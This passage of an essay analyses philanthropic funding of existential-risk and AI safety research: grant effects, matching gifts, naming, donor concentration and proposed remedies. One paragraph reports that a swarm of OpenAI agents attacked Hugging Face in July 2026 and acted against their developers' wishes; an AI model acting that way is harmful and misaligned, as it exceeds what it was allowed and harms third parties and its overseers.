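Myers's price is probably too high for computer science. At that price, the 2015 competition could hardly have changed an established professor's direction, since its median award was $125,000, often spread over three years. But biomedical scientists often need individual pieces of equipment that cost more than $100,000, whereas someone who works on the theory of AI safety can change topic without buying much. Training, habits and reputation still hold people back, and may have done so especially in 2015, when AI safety had little standing among computer scientists.

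Like existential-risk grants, the NIH's calls are meant for subjects that scientists have tended to avoid. NIH staff told Myers that they design the calls to fill these gaps. Targeted grants also seem to attract more productive scientists, whose extra output may more than make up for the cost.

In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) matched 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience, comparing those who had won grants on themes chosen by the funder with those who had proposed their own aims. Researchers funded to work on the funder's themes changed topic more, but both groups tended to return to their earlier topics when the grants ended.

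A study in Norway and Switzerland found even less effect. The Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger changes than ordinary ones. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant concentrated more on particular topics, but the rest of the researchers' work changed much less. A donor who counts only the papers that acknowledge the grant will therefore overestimate the change. For example, a computer scientist might write three papers on AI safety with a grant and carry on with 20 others as before.

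Both studies are about public funders. RoRI's researchers have also collected data on grants from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which is private and Danish, according to *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*. Results for that foundation would be a closer comparison to funders of existential-risk research, although it is much larger and more conventional than most of them.

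Evidence from American energy research is more encouraging for donors. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who won clean energy grants with similar scientists who didn't, and found that the winners' work moved closer to the topic of the grant. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an agency that tries to bring new scientists into the subject, and smaller for the NSF's general calls. This supports the decision to invite newcomers in 2015.

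Comparing grant winners only with scientists who never applied may exaggerate the effect of the money. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) followed winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who hadn't applied to calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. Applicants moved towards the call's subject more than non-applicants did, but rejected applicants moved about as much as winners.

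Suppose that grant winners, rejected applicants and researchers who never applied all start with 10% of their papers on the subject of the call. Five years later the figure is 20% for both winners and rejected applicants and 12% for those who never applied. Comparing winners with non-applicants suggests that the grant raised the share by 8 percentage points, while comparing them with rejected applicants suggests that it had no effect.

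The Swedish result has two possible explanations, which Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have separated. Scientists may have become interested in the topic while writing their proposals, in which case the call influenced even those who got no money. Or they may have applied because they were already moving in that direction. Some 260 applicants won nothing in the 2015 competition, so the institute influenced far more people than it paid if the first explanation is right, but it may have influenced very few if the second is.

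Moving scientists to new topics can also make their work worse. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) links changes of topic to less influential publications, and recommends funding people who already work on the topic. This is sensible advice for a donor to AI safety in 2026, but it would have been much less useful to Martin in 2005 or Tallinn in 2012, when there were so few people to fund.

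All of these researchers studied people who had already published, which let them measure a change. But existential-risk donors spent much of their money on new posts, doctoral students and young visitors. A student has no old subject to return to when a grant ends, so the effect might last much longer. Young researchers may also leave the field, though, if it has no permanent jobs. Nobody seems to have followed such students long enough to find out.

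### Whether a matching offer brings in new money

Fundraisers can usually name a matching offer that succeeded, but it can be hard to tell how much of the money came because of the offer. In 2001 the US government restricted its funding of research on human embryonic stem cells, and scientists at Harvard turned to private donors. Murray reports that Howard and Stella Heffron committed $5 million as a challenge grant, and that Harvard's stem cell institute reached $40 million in less than two years. Other donors might have given without the Heffrons' offer, to get round the government's restrictions.

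For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List ran an experiment with a non-profit that wrote to more than 50,000 of its previous donors. Some letters offered no match, while others promised $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar given. Offering a match increased both the share of people who gave and the money raised per letter, but the $2 and $3 matches raised no more than the $1 match.

If a higher match ratio doesn't attract more gifts, a large donor has a reason to keep the ratio low. Suppose other people will give a centre $3 million in response to any match. A one-to-one match costs the donor $3 million, and a three-to-one match costs $9 million. The centre benefits from the additional $6 million, but that money attracts no further gifts, so the donor could just as well give it with no conditions.

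The effect also depended on who received the letter. According to J-PAL's *Effect of Matching Ratios on Charitable Giving in the United States*, the match raised 55% more per letter in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and made little difference in the other states. Because responses differed this much within one mailing list, the average is weak evidence of how a few millionaires would respond. Someone who answers a fundraising letter makes a small decision, probably in a few minutes, whereas a donor considering a $1 million gift to Oxford can take months, negotiate the purpose, and ask whether the matching money would be available anyway.

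Karlan and List compared a match with no match, but a donor can also give the money unconditionally and let the charity announce it. The economists Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul tested this option in *Matched Fundraising*, an experiment with letters to operagoers in Munich. Announcing a large gift raised more from other people than offering to use it for matching.

One likely reason is that a large gift reassures people that a project is sound, whether or not it comes with conditions. If the same were true of universities, Martin might have raised as much by giving the School his second $50 million outright and publicising it. The School could also have spent that money on subjects with no other donor. But a one-year deadline gives fundraisers a reason to press for a decision, which matters more when they are approaching a few large donors than when they are sending thousands of letters.

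From 2008 to 2011, the British government ran a national matching scheme that added public money to private gifts to English universities. Universities across England could take part, so there was no similar group without the offer to compare them with, and the scheme began during a financial crisis. Changes in donations over those years are therefore weak evidence of the match's effect. Martin's challenge ran during the same period, which makes the effect of his offer even harder to isolate.

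### How to calculate additionality

The new outside money that a match brings in is:

new outside money = matched gifts × (1 − share that would have come anyway)

If a donor matches $50 million in gifts dollar for dollar, and 40% of that money would have come without the match, the match brought in $30 million in additional gifts. That is 60 cents for each dollar the matching donor gave.

The 40% is an assumption, because nobody knows what Martin's 30 donors would have done without his offer. The letters give a rough idea of how large the share can be. Where the match raised 55% more, $100 of every $155 given, or about 65%, would have come anyway. On that basis, $50 million of matched gifts would contain about $18 million of new money. In the states where the match made little difference, nearly all of the money would have come anyway.

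The donors may also have diverted some or all of the new $30 million from other research. Multiplying again by the share they did not divert accounts for this.

| What the donors would otherwise have done with the $30 million | New money for the university | New money for research as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Given none of it to other research | $30 million | $30 million |
| Given half of it to other research | $30 million | $15 million |
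| Given all of it to other research | $30 million | Nothing |

Whether the last row is a failure depends on which research lost the money. Someone who thinks existential-risk research is badly neglected would be pleased to see $30 million move to it from a well-funded part of medicine. If the money moved from an existential-risk centre at Cambridge to one at Oxford, the field would gain no money. Existential-risk research has few large donors, and they tend to know the same centres, so movement within the field may be quite common.

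An outside donor's gift of $1 million brings in $1 million of matching money only if nobody else would have claimed that money. Donors claimed Martin's whole pledge by the deadline. If another donor had been waiting, any one of the 30 could have withdrawn and the School would still have received the full pledge.

A university could learn more by running its next matching challenge as an experiment. The School, which had more than 35 applications in 2010, could have made a matching offer to a randomly chosen half, had its fundraisers seek donors for all of them, and compared the results. With such small groups, only a large difference would have been convincing, but even knowing whether there was one would improve on the current evidence. Applicants without an offer would have had good reason to complain.

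### What a donor's name commits a university to

In 2019 Stephen Schwarzman, a co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, gave Oxford £150 million for a new humanities building and an Institute for Ethics in AI. Oxford named the building the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, but the institute, which is part of the Faculty of Philosophy, does not carry his name.

A university that names a building or unit after a donor usually agrees to keep the name for as long as the building or unit lasts, or for a fixed number of years. Naming alone does not commit the university to employing anyone. Any further obligations depend on the gift agreement, which may set a purpose for the money, provide for an endowment, or require the university to consult the donor before it makes changes. Oxford could close the Institute for Ethics in AI without taking Schwarzman's name off the building,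 though the agreement might give him other grounds to object.

A building does commit the university to heating, repairing and filling it long after the gift is spent. That gives the university a reason to keep the humanities active there, but not to keep any particular institute open. The institute was still open when the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, both in the same faculty, closed. But it also benefited from a much larger gift, shared with the rest of the humanities, so its survival is weak evidence about the value of a name.

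Murray notes that individuals most often support research through buildings and endowments, while foundations with expert staff tend to make research grants. Buildings and endowments are more naturally named after donors than grants are. Most of the main existential-risk centres relied on grants and were not named after a donor.

No study seems to compare how long named and unnamed research centres last. Among seven university units that have supported existential-risk research, two are named after donors, the Oxford Martin School and the Leverhulme centre at Cambridge, and both are still open. Of the other five, CSER and the centres at Berkeley and Georgetown are open, and the two Oxford institutes have closed. Even if the names made no difference, there would be a 48% chance that both named units were among the five still open (5/7 × 4/6).

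The School has kept Martin's name, but the Oxford institute that had it earlier was already the "former" James Martin Institute when it joined the programme on cities.

A larger comparison would also need to account for what each unit was like before it was named. In 2007 David Koch gave MIT $100 million, half of it for a building, and the cancer centre MIT had founded in 1974 became the Koch Institute. If the institute still exists in 50 years, its name will be a poor explanation, since the centre had already lasted 33 years without it. Donors like to put their names on units that are already successful, so a simple count of surviving units would overstate how much a name helps them last.

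MIT named the Koch Institute after one donor, although more than 100 grants from government health institutes and foundations helped pay for its research.

Koch's money changed how MIT arranged its scientists, bringing biologists and engineers together in the institute's 40 laboratories. Murray describes this as a new way to organise research, but she doesn't show whether MIT created the scientists' posts or moved them from other departments. No one seems to have measured this for named institutes in general.

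Testing whether a large gift adds posts to a university or displaces existing ones would require counting the posts in every department for several years before and after the gift, both there and at similar universities that received no such gift. If the university gained ten posts in AI ethics and lost none elsewhere, the gift probably paid for an expansion. If it also lost six posts in history and classics while the comparison universities lost none, the new posts probably replaced some of the old ones. The university might well think that a good exchange, but the donor's £150 million would then have added fewer posts overall than the announcement suggested.

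## The dispute over concentrated donor influence

Coefficient Giving provided roughly 70% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. Critics argue that when one funder pays for so much of a field, researchers come to share its assumptions or grow afraid to question them. Defenders answer that few other donors were willing to fund the work.

### How concentrated the money is

There seems to be no good estimate of funding for existential-risk research as a whole. The best figures cover AI safety and come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) by Manifund, a website through which donors support projects. The bulletin lists 13 funders, including Manifund itself. The table gives its figures as of 1 November 2026, with totals and shares calculated from them.

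| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Nothing | $45 million |
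| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

Coefficient Giving's share is falling even though its spending will more than double, because the other funders together expect to give about five times as much as in 2025.

Manifund compiled the table from grant databases, funders' statements, job advertisements and some guesswork. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure for 2025, $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building, which would reduce Coefficient Giving's share to 69%. The 2026 column is less certain because the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has published no list of its AI safety grants. Without Manifund's estimate for the foundation, Coefficient Giving's expected share would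 be 62%. The table omits government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding could be much lower under a broader definition of the field. Coefficient Giving has estimated that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million that year to technical safety, security and field-building, which would be 22% to 37% of the total. Its share was probably higher, because the $168 million seems to leave out grants for AI policy.

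A list of funders also doesn't show whose money they distribute. Jaan Tallinn has long been the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but Dustin Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. Moskovitz also gives to Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar procedure. A centre that applies to either fund to depend less on Coefficient Giving may still end up with Moskovitz's money. However, the amount Coefficient Giving directs from other donors more than doubled in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

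Manifund (2026) also runs Trace, a database of more than 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion. Manifund sorts the grants by cause mostly with AI, and estimates totals for funders that don't publish them. For one of these funders, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, it can itemise only 9% of an estimated $47 million. Neither source shows how much of the field's money goes to universities. At the two Oxford institutes that have closed, the largest funder's share of funding reached about 80%.

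### Whether funders choose people who agree with them

Campos and Schiff describe a field with an unusually strong shared culture, and they quote other scholars who call it a "near-monoculture". The field grew out of transhumanism and a community of self-described rationalists around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000. Members of this community and of Bostrom's institute wrote most of the early work on AI risk, and researchers still use their vocabulary. According to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy's money later let it express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels.

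They also describe a change around 2015 and 2016, which is better evidence of a donor's influence than the shared culture is. The early writers thought that making advanced AI safe was extremely hard and that progress might accelerate suddenly. Influence then moved to people who expected more gradual progress and thought the technical problems more manageable, including Dario Amodei, the researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's money strengthened one side of an existing argument, much as Musk's gift to Texas supported economists who already shared his interest in population.

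*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes how newcomers enter this culture. The paper examines web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argues that they reinforce one another. It gives the hypothetical example of a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career with the community's help and then works on language models while following the community's forums. Donors have funded many of these steps.

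Both studies interpret the field's history and practices. Neither compares the beliefs of grant recipients with those of rejected applicants, so neither can show how strongly funders select for agreement. Campos and Schiff call for interviews and historical research. They also report deep disagreements within the field, such as whether to work with AI companies or campaign for a pause in development, so "monoculture" is too strong a word.

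Defenders can reply that peer review also rewards conformity. The Danish and British funders that Madsen studied tended to agree with one another, and university panels were slow to accept existential risk as a subject. This is good reason not to assume that ordinary funders would have chosen more freely. But academic review tests some things that a sympathetic grant-maker may overlook. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths. Campos and Schiff mention research that appeared on forums without formal peer review.

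A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This speeds up grants, but it also means a mistaken assumption has to get past only two people.

### Whether researchers censor themselves

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk. This approach defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys a very large amount of future value, measured by utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist standards. They argue that most people don't hold these values, that the approach suits the interests of elites who help create the risks, and that the field needs a wider range of definitions and methods.

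Cremer also published an account of how colleagues received the drafts. She and Kemp showed the paper to more than 20 people, about half of whom they had chosen as likely sceptics, and released the 28th version. By her account, senior scholars told them privately that people could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy for criticising central figures in effective altruism. Some tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, though others in the movement helped them improve it.

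This account comes from one side, and the scholars who gave the warnings are anonymous. But it is specific, and Cremer added that she didn't know whether the fears were justified. It is fairly good evidence that some researchers were afraid of losing funding, though not evidence that a donor punished anyone.

Later events give the defenders some support. William MacAskill replied publicly that he was sorry about the pressure and offered to help find money for serious criticism of longtermism. The paper later became a chapter in an academic anthology. Open Philanthropy had also funded positions at the Global Priorities Institute while David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen published arguments against longtermism there.

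Their papers, however, were a safer kind of criticism, because disputing an argument about future generations is normal work for a philosopher and may even make the funder's subject more respectable. Cremer and Kemp also questioned who held power in the field and who paid for it, which a donor could resent even while welcoming philosophical disagreement. Kemp also had less to lose than a researcher at an institute that relied on Open Philanthropy, because he worked at CSER, which had several other funders.

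Funders sometimes react to public statements. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew the rest of a recommended grant in October 2026 because of the recipient's public statements, which it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The decision may have been reasonable, but it shows researchers that they can lose a grant over a remark, and they may not know in advance which remarks will have that effect.

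Neither a lack of critical papers nor the existence of a few can show whether researchers censor themselves because of funders. An anonymous survey could provide better evidence without asking anyone to confess. Half of the researchers would see four ordinary statements about working life and report only how many applied to them. The other half would see the same four plus "I have held back a criticism because of a funder". If the first group averaged 1.8 and the second 2.1, the difference would mean that about 30% of researchers had held back a criticism. The method needs several hundred people in each group, because with fewer the estimate could be off by 20 percentage points or more.

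### Whether donors favour AI over other dangers

Cremer and Kemp added up Open Philanthropy's grants made up to the start of December 2021 and found $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for other work on global catastrophic risk. AI accounted for 59% of the total, although some of those grants had nothing to do with existential risk.

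The imbalance has since grown. Over 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $519 million to AI safety and $95 million to biosecurity. AI safety's share of that combined total was about 85%, up from 66% in the earlier period, though the categories may not match exactly.

It is easy to show that Coefficient Giving prefers AI, but harder to show that this preference is a mistake. Other donors already give much larger sums to climate work, which is a fair reason to put the next dollar elsewhere. But most climate money pays for cutting emissions, and very little of it is likely to reach researchers who study how warming could cause whole societies to collapse. Research on huge volcanic eruptions probably gets very little money too. A funder that looked only for neglected subjects would probably have spent more on both than Coefficient Giving has. The organization also considers how likely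 and how severe it thinks each danger is, and those estimates depend mostly on its staff's judgment.

Gebru and Torres go further and object to the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass people at almost any mental task. They argue that this goal grew out of a group of ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, with roots in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They say companies talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability while building systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly. Timnit Gebru founded DAIR, a research institute that studies harms from AI, after Google forced her out in a dispute over a paper on language models. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents Gebru's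 paper with Torres.

Their historical claim doesn't settle whether a particular grant is worthwhile. Whether a test for dangerous behaviour in an AI system works doesn't depend on the beliefs of the people who first called for it. Their description also fits some donors badly. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, which few people who wanted to race towards AGI would support.

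The charge fits better with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Campos and Schiff set out both sides. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated a technology that the funder considered dangerous. Defenders say that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety. The grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that Musk and other donors had already announced for OpenAI, so it probably made little difference to the pace of AI. It is also doubtful that Open Philanthropy's influence made much difference, given how quickly OpenAI grew.

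Campos and Schiff make the more practical criticism that donors and researchers treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem, which left little for the general public to do. Donors and researchers also had close friends and colleagues in the AI companies, which may have made them reluctant to fund campaigns against those companies. By contrast, Henry Spira, an early campaigner for animal welfare, won changes from large companies by threatening their reputations while negotiating with their staff. A movement with few ordinary supporters can't do this as easily, and dependence on a few rich donors leaves it exposed to their failures, as when FTX collapsed.

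It has become harder to call all of this work speculative. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving helped to start, to analyse the attack. Researchers can now study real systems that act against their developers' wishes, although the incident doesn't show that AI will cause human extinction.

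### Whether private wealth should set public priorities

One objection to concentrated donor influence applies even if the donor has perfect judgment. The political philosopher Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* that large foundations exercise power without answering to voters or customers, and that the public subsidises them through tax relief. If a donor deducts a $1 million gift from income taxed at 35%, the gift costs the donor $650,000 and the government $350,000 in lost tax, but other taxpayers have no say in its purpose.

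Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist, argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* that philanthropy can create unequal relationships even when the money does good. On her view, a grant with excellent results can still be objectionable, because the recipients may have depended on one person's favour. Cremer and Kemp make the related point that existential-risk researchers claim to speak about the future of all humanity, but many of them use values that most of humanity doesn't share.

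Reich also defends foundations on the grounds that they can support experiments that take decades or will probably fail, whereas companies usually need profits within a few years and politicians need votes. If an experiment works, the public can adopt it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, argues similarly in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview with Smith (2026). He says philanthropy suits "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument but neither a majority of voters nor a market. He adds that donors can build expertise on AI safety before governments are ready to regulate.

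Grant data cannot settle a disagreement about principle, but the facts do affect how widely Reich's defence applies. It was strongest in 2005, when research councils had shown little interest in existential risk, and is weaker now that the American and British governments fund AI safety research. It also applies better to research than to policy work. Officials can examine and ignore the results when a foundation funds a new method for testing AI systems, but a foundation that funds those officials' advisers already has a part in the decision.

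Scale also matters, because a foundation that tries out a few neglected ideas leaves most choices to others, while one that commits $1 billion a year in a small field makes many of those choices itself. Coefficient Giving has at least tried to remove one private interest. Manifund reports that since October 2026, Coefficient Giving's policy has been to donate its equity in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity. This reduces any financial motive, but the funder keeps the power that worries Reich and Saunders-Hastings.

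Longtermists can reply that democracy has its own bias, since people who are not yet born cannot vote. This is a reason for someone to represent future people, but it doesn't show that billionaires should be the ones to do it.

### The claim that outside money does more good

In 2025 Coefficient Giving said it could typically point outside donors to grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Marginal grants are the ones Good Ventures would make with its next dollar, so they are less cost-effective than its average grant.

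Coefficient Giving gives four reasons for other donors to contribute: Good Ventures declines some excellent opportunities, perhaps including some conservative policy groups; an outside gift can work as an implicit match; other funders can notice what Coefficient Giving has missed; and the field has too little money for the size of the danger.

The effect of an implicit match is smaller than it looks. Say that a dollar from Good Ventures does 1 unit of good in its marginal use and that a dollar does *v* units at some policy group. An outsider gives the group a dollar, which does *v* units of good and lets the group accept another dollar from Good Ventures. That second dollar also does *v* units, but it would have done 1 unit elsewhere:

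value of the outside dollar = v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

If the group is no better than the marginal grant, *v* is 1 and the match adds nothing. An outside dollar is worth twice as much as a marginal dollar if *v* is 1.5, and five times as much if *v* is 3. The claim therefore requires the group to be clearly better, though not extraordinarily better, than what Good Ventures would fund next.

Of the other reasons, Good Ventures' refusals are the strongest, because they could easily leave some very good grants unfunded. Blind spots are a weaker explanation for this estimate, because Coefficient Giving has already seen any opportunity it can recommend. The general shortage of money is a reason to give to AI safety, but it also makes Good Ventures' own next grant more valuable, so it can't explain a difference in value between that grant and another donor's.

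Coefficient Giving published the estimate without a calculation and used it to attract donors who would give at least $250,000 a year. The estimate may also be out of date, since the field's expected budget has more than tripled since 2025. Still, Coefficient Giving admitted that its main donor's preferences left better grants unfunded, which is much of what critics of concentrated funding argue.

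### What the remedies would cost

More donors would be the most direct remedy, and more may be coming. If Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public as planned, new philanthropic assets would total $370 billion, according to an estimate in Smith's article. If the owners gave away 10% a year and 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year, as much as all 13 funders expect to give in 2026. But much of this wealth would come from AI companies, with the conflicts of interest that company donors bring. The Astralis Foundation avoids these conflicts by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, but this excludes the largest new source of funding.

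New donors will also need advice, and Smith expects Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for their money. Coefficient Giving already advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. New donors who follow the same adviser will add less variety to the funding than donors who choose grants independently.

The same problem affects recipients who look for several funders. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, names five main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. One is Coefficient Giving, and another is CSET, whose largest donor has been Open Philanthropy. Two of the five therefore draw on much the same source of money.

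Independent donors can find projects that the largest funder missed. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives the example of Timaeus, a research group started in 2023 with $143,000 from four people. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, a new organisation to which Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million. Manifund chose this example to raise money, so it is weak evidence about the average small grant, but it shows how a second opinion can help.

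Having more independent donors would also lead to more mistakes. If each of five donors has a 30% chance of supporting a good but unusual project, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. But if each has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 41% chance that at least one will fund it. That risk is acceptable for most university research, because a bad philosophy paper does little harm, but it would be much less acceptable for experiments on dangerous viruses.

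*We're building grantmaking.ai* warns that AI safety has too few grant-makers to spend the expected billions of dollars well, especially on small projects. The first round of the project it describes drew 581 applications and funded 33, at about $30,000 each.

Endowments would protect researchers from a donor's changes of mind, but at a 4% payout they tie up 25 times what they provide each year. Coefficient Giving thinks AI may transform the world within a few years and that money now is worth more than money later, so it has little reason to endow a centre, though a university might reasonably disagree. A donor could still endow just the few senior posts that a centre most needs to survive and fund the rest with term grants.

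Independent selection panels take time and add some expense. Lightcone Commons charges a 5% fee on top of grants, including 2 percentage points for its evaluators. On a $45 million round, the fee would be up to $2.25 million, a modest price if the evaluators are good. The evaluators don't work for the donors, but several come from the community that critics consider too uniform, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A panel can therefore free researchers from one donor's preferences while still sharing the field's assumptions.

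Panels can be slow too. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mainly funds academics, planned to decide two AI safety competitions in summer 2026 but had announced no winners by November. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to involve mathematicians in AI safety. Few university committees could review such a plan that quickly, but a few more weeks would hardly matter for an institute meant to last many years.

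In 2026, the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process did not arrange some of the grants that the fund's evaluators had recommended. The company's head admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company then asked nine outside organisations, including Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, but says they had no power to decide. Such advice may improve decisions, but it does not protect rejected applicants from the donors.

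Publishing gift agreements would be one of the cheapest remedies. A university could remove bank details and private addresses and post the rest, so that outsiders could see whether the donor had restricted the topic, kept a right to be consulted or set conditions for renewal. Some donors would object to the publicity, and a few might give elsewhere. Publication would have answered the main question about Musk's gift to Texas, which was whether he tied the money to a subject. It wouldn't reveal informal understandings or researchers' private fears.

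Public money would best answer the objection about democracy, since a legislature can change a research council's budget. The American government has started another programme, AI Forge, which offers university-led teams about $1.5 million each for a year of work on topics such as interpretability and control. But public funders also have their own priorities. AI Forge is open only to American universities, and one of its sponsors is DARPA, the military's research agency.

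Governments would also have to spend far more to change who dominates the field. Other funders would have to add about $1.15 billion in 2026 to bring Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion down to a third of the total. That increase is roughly 32 times what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round.
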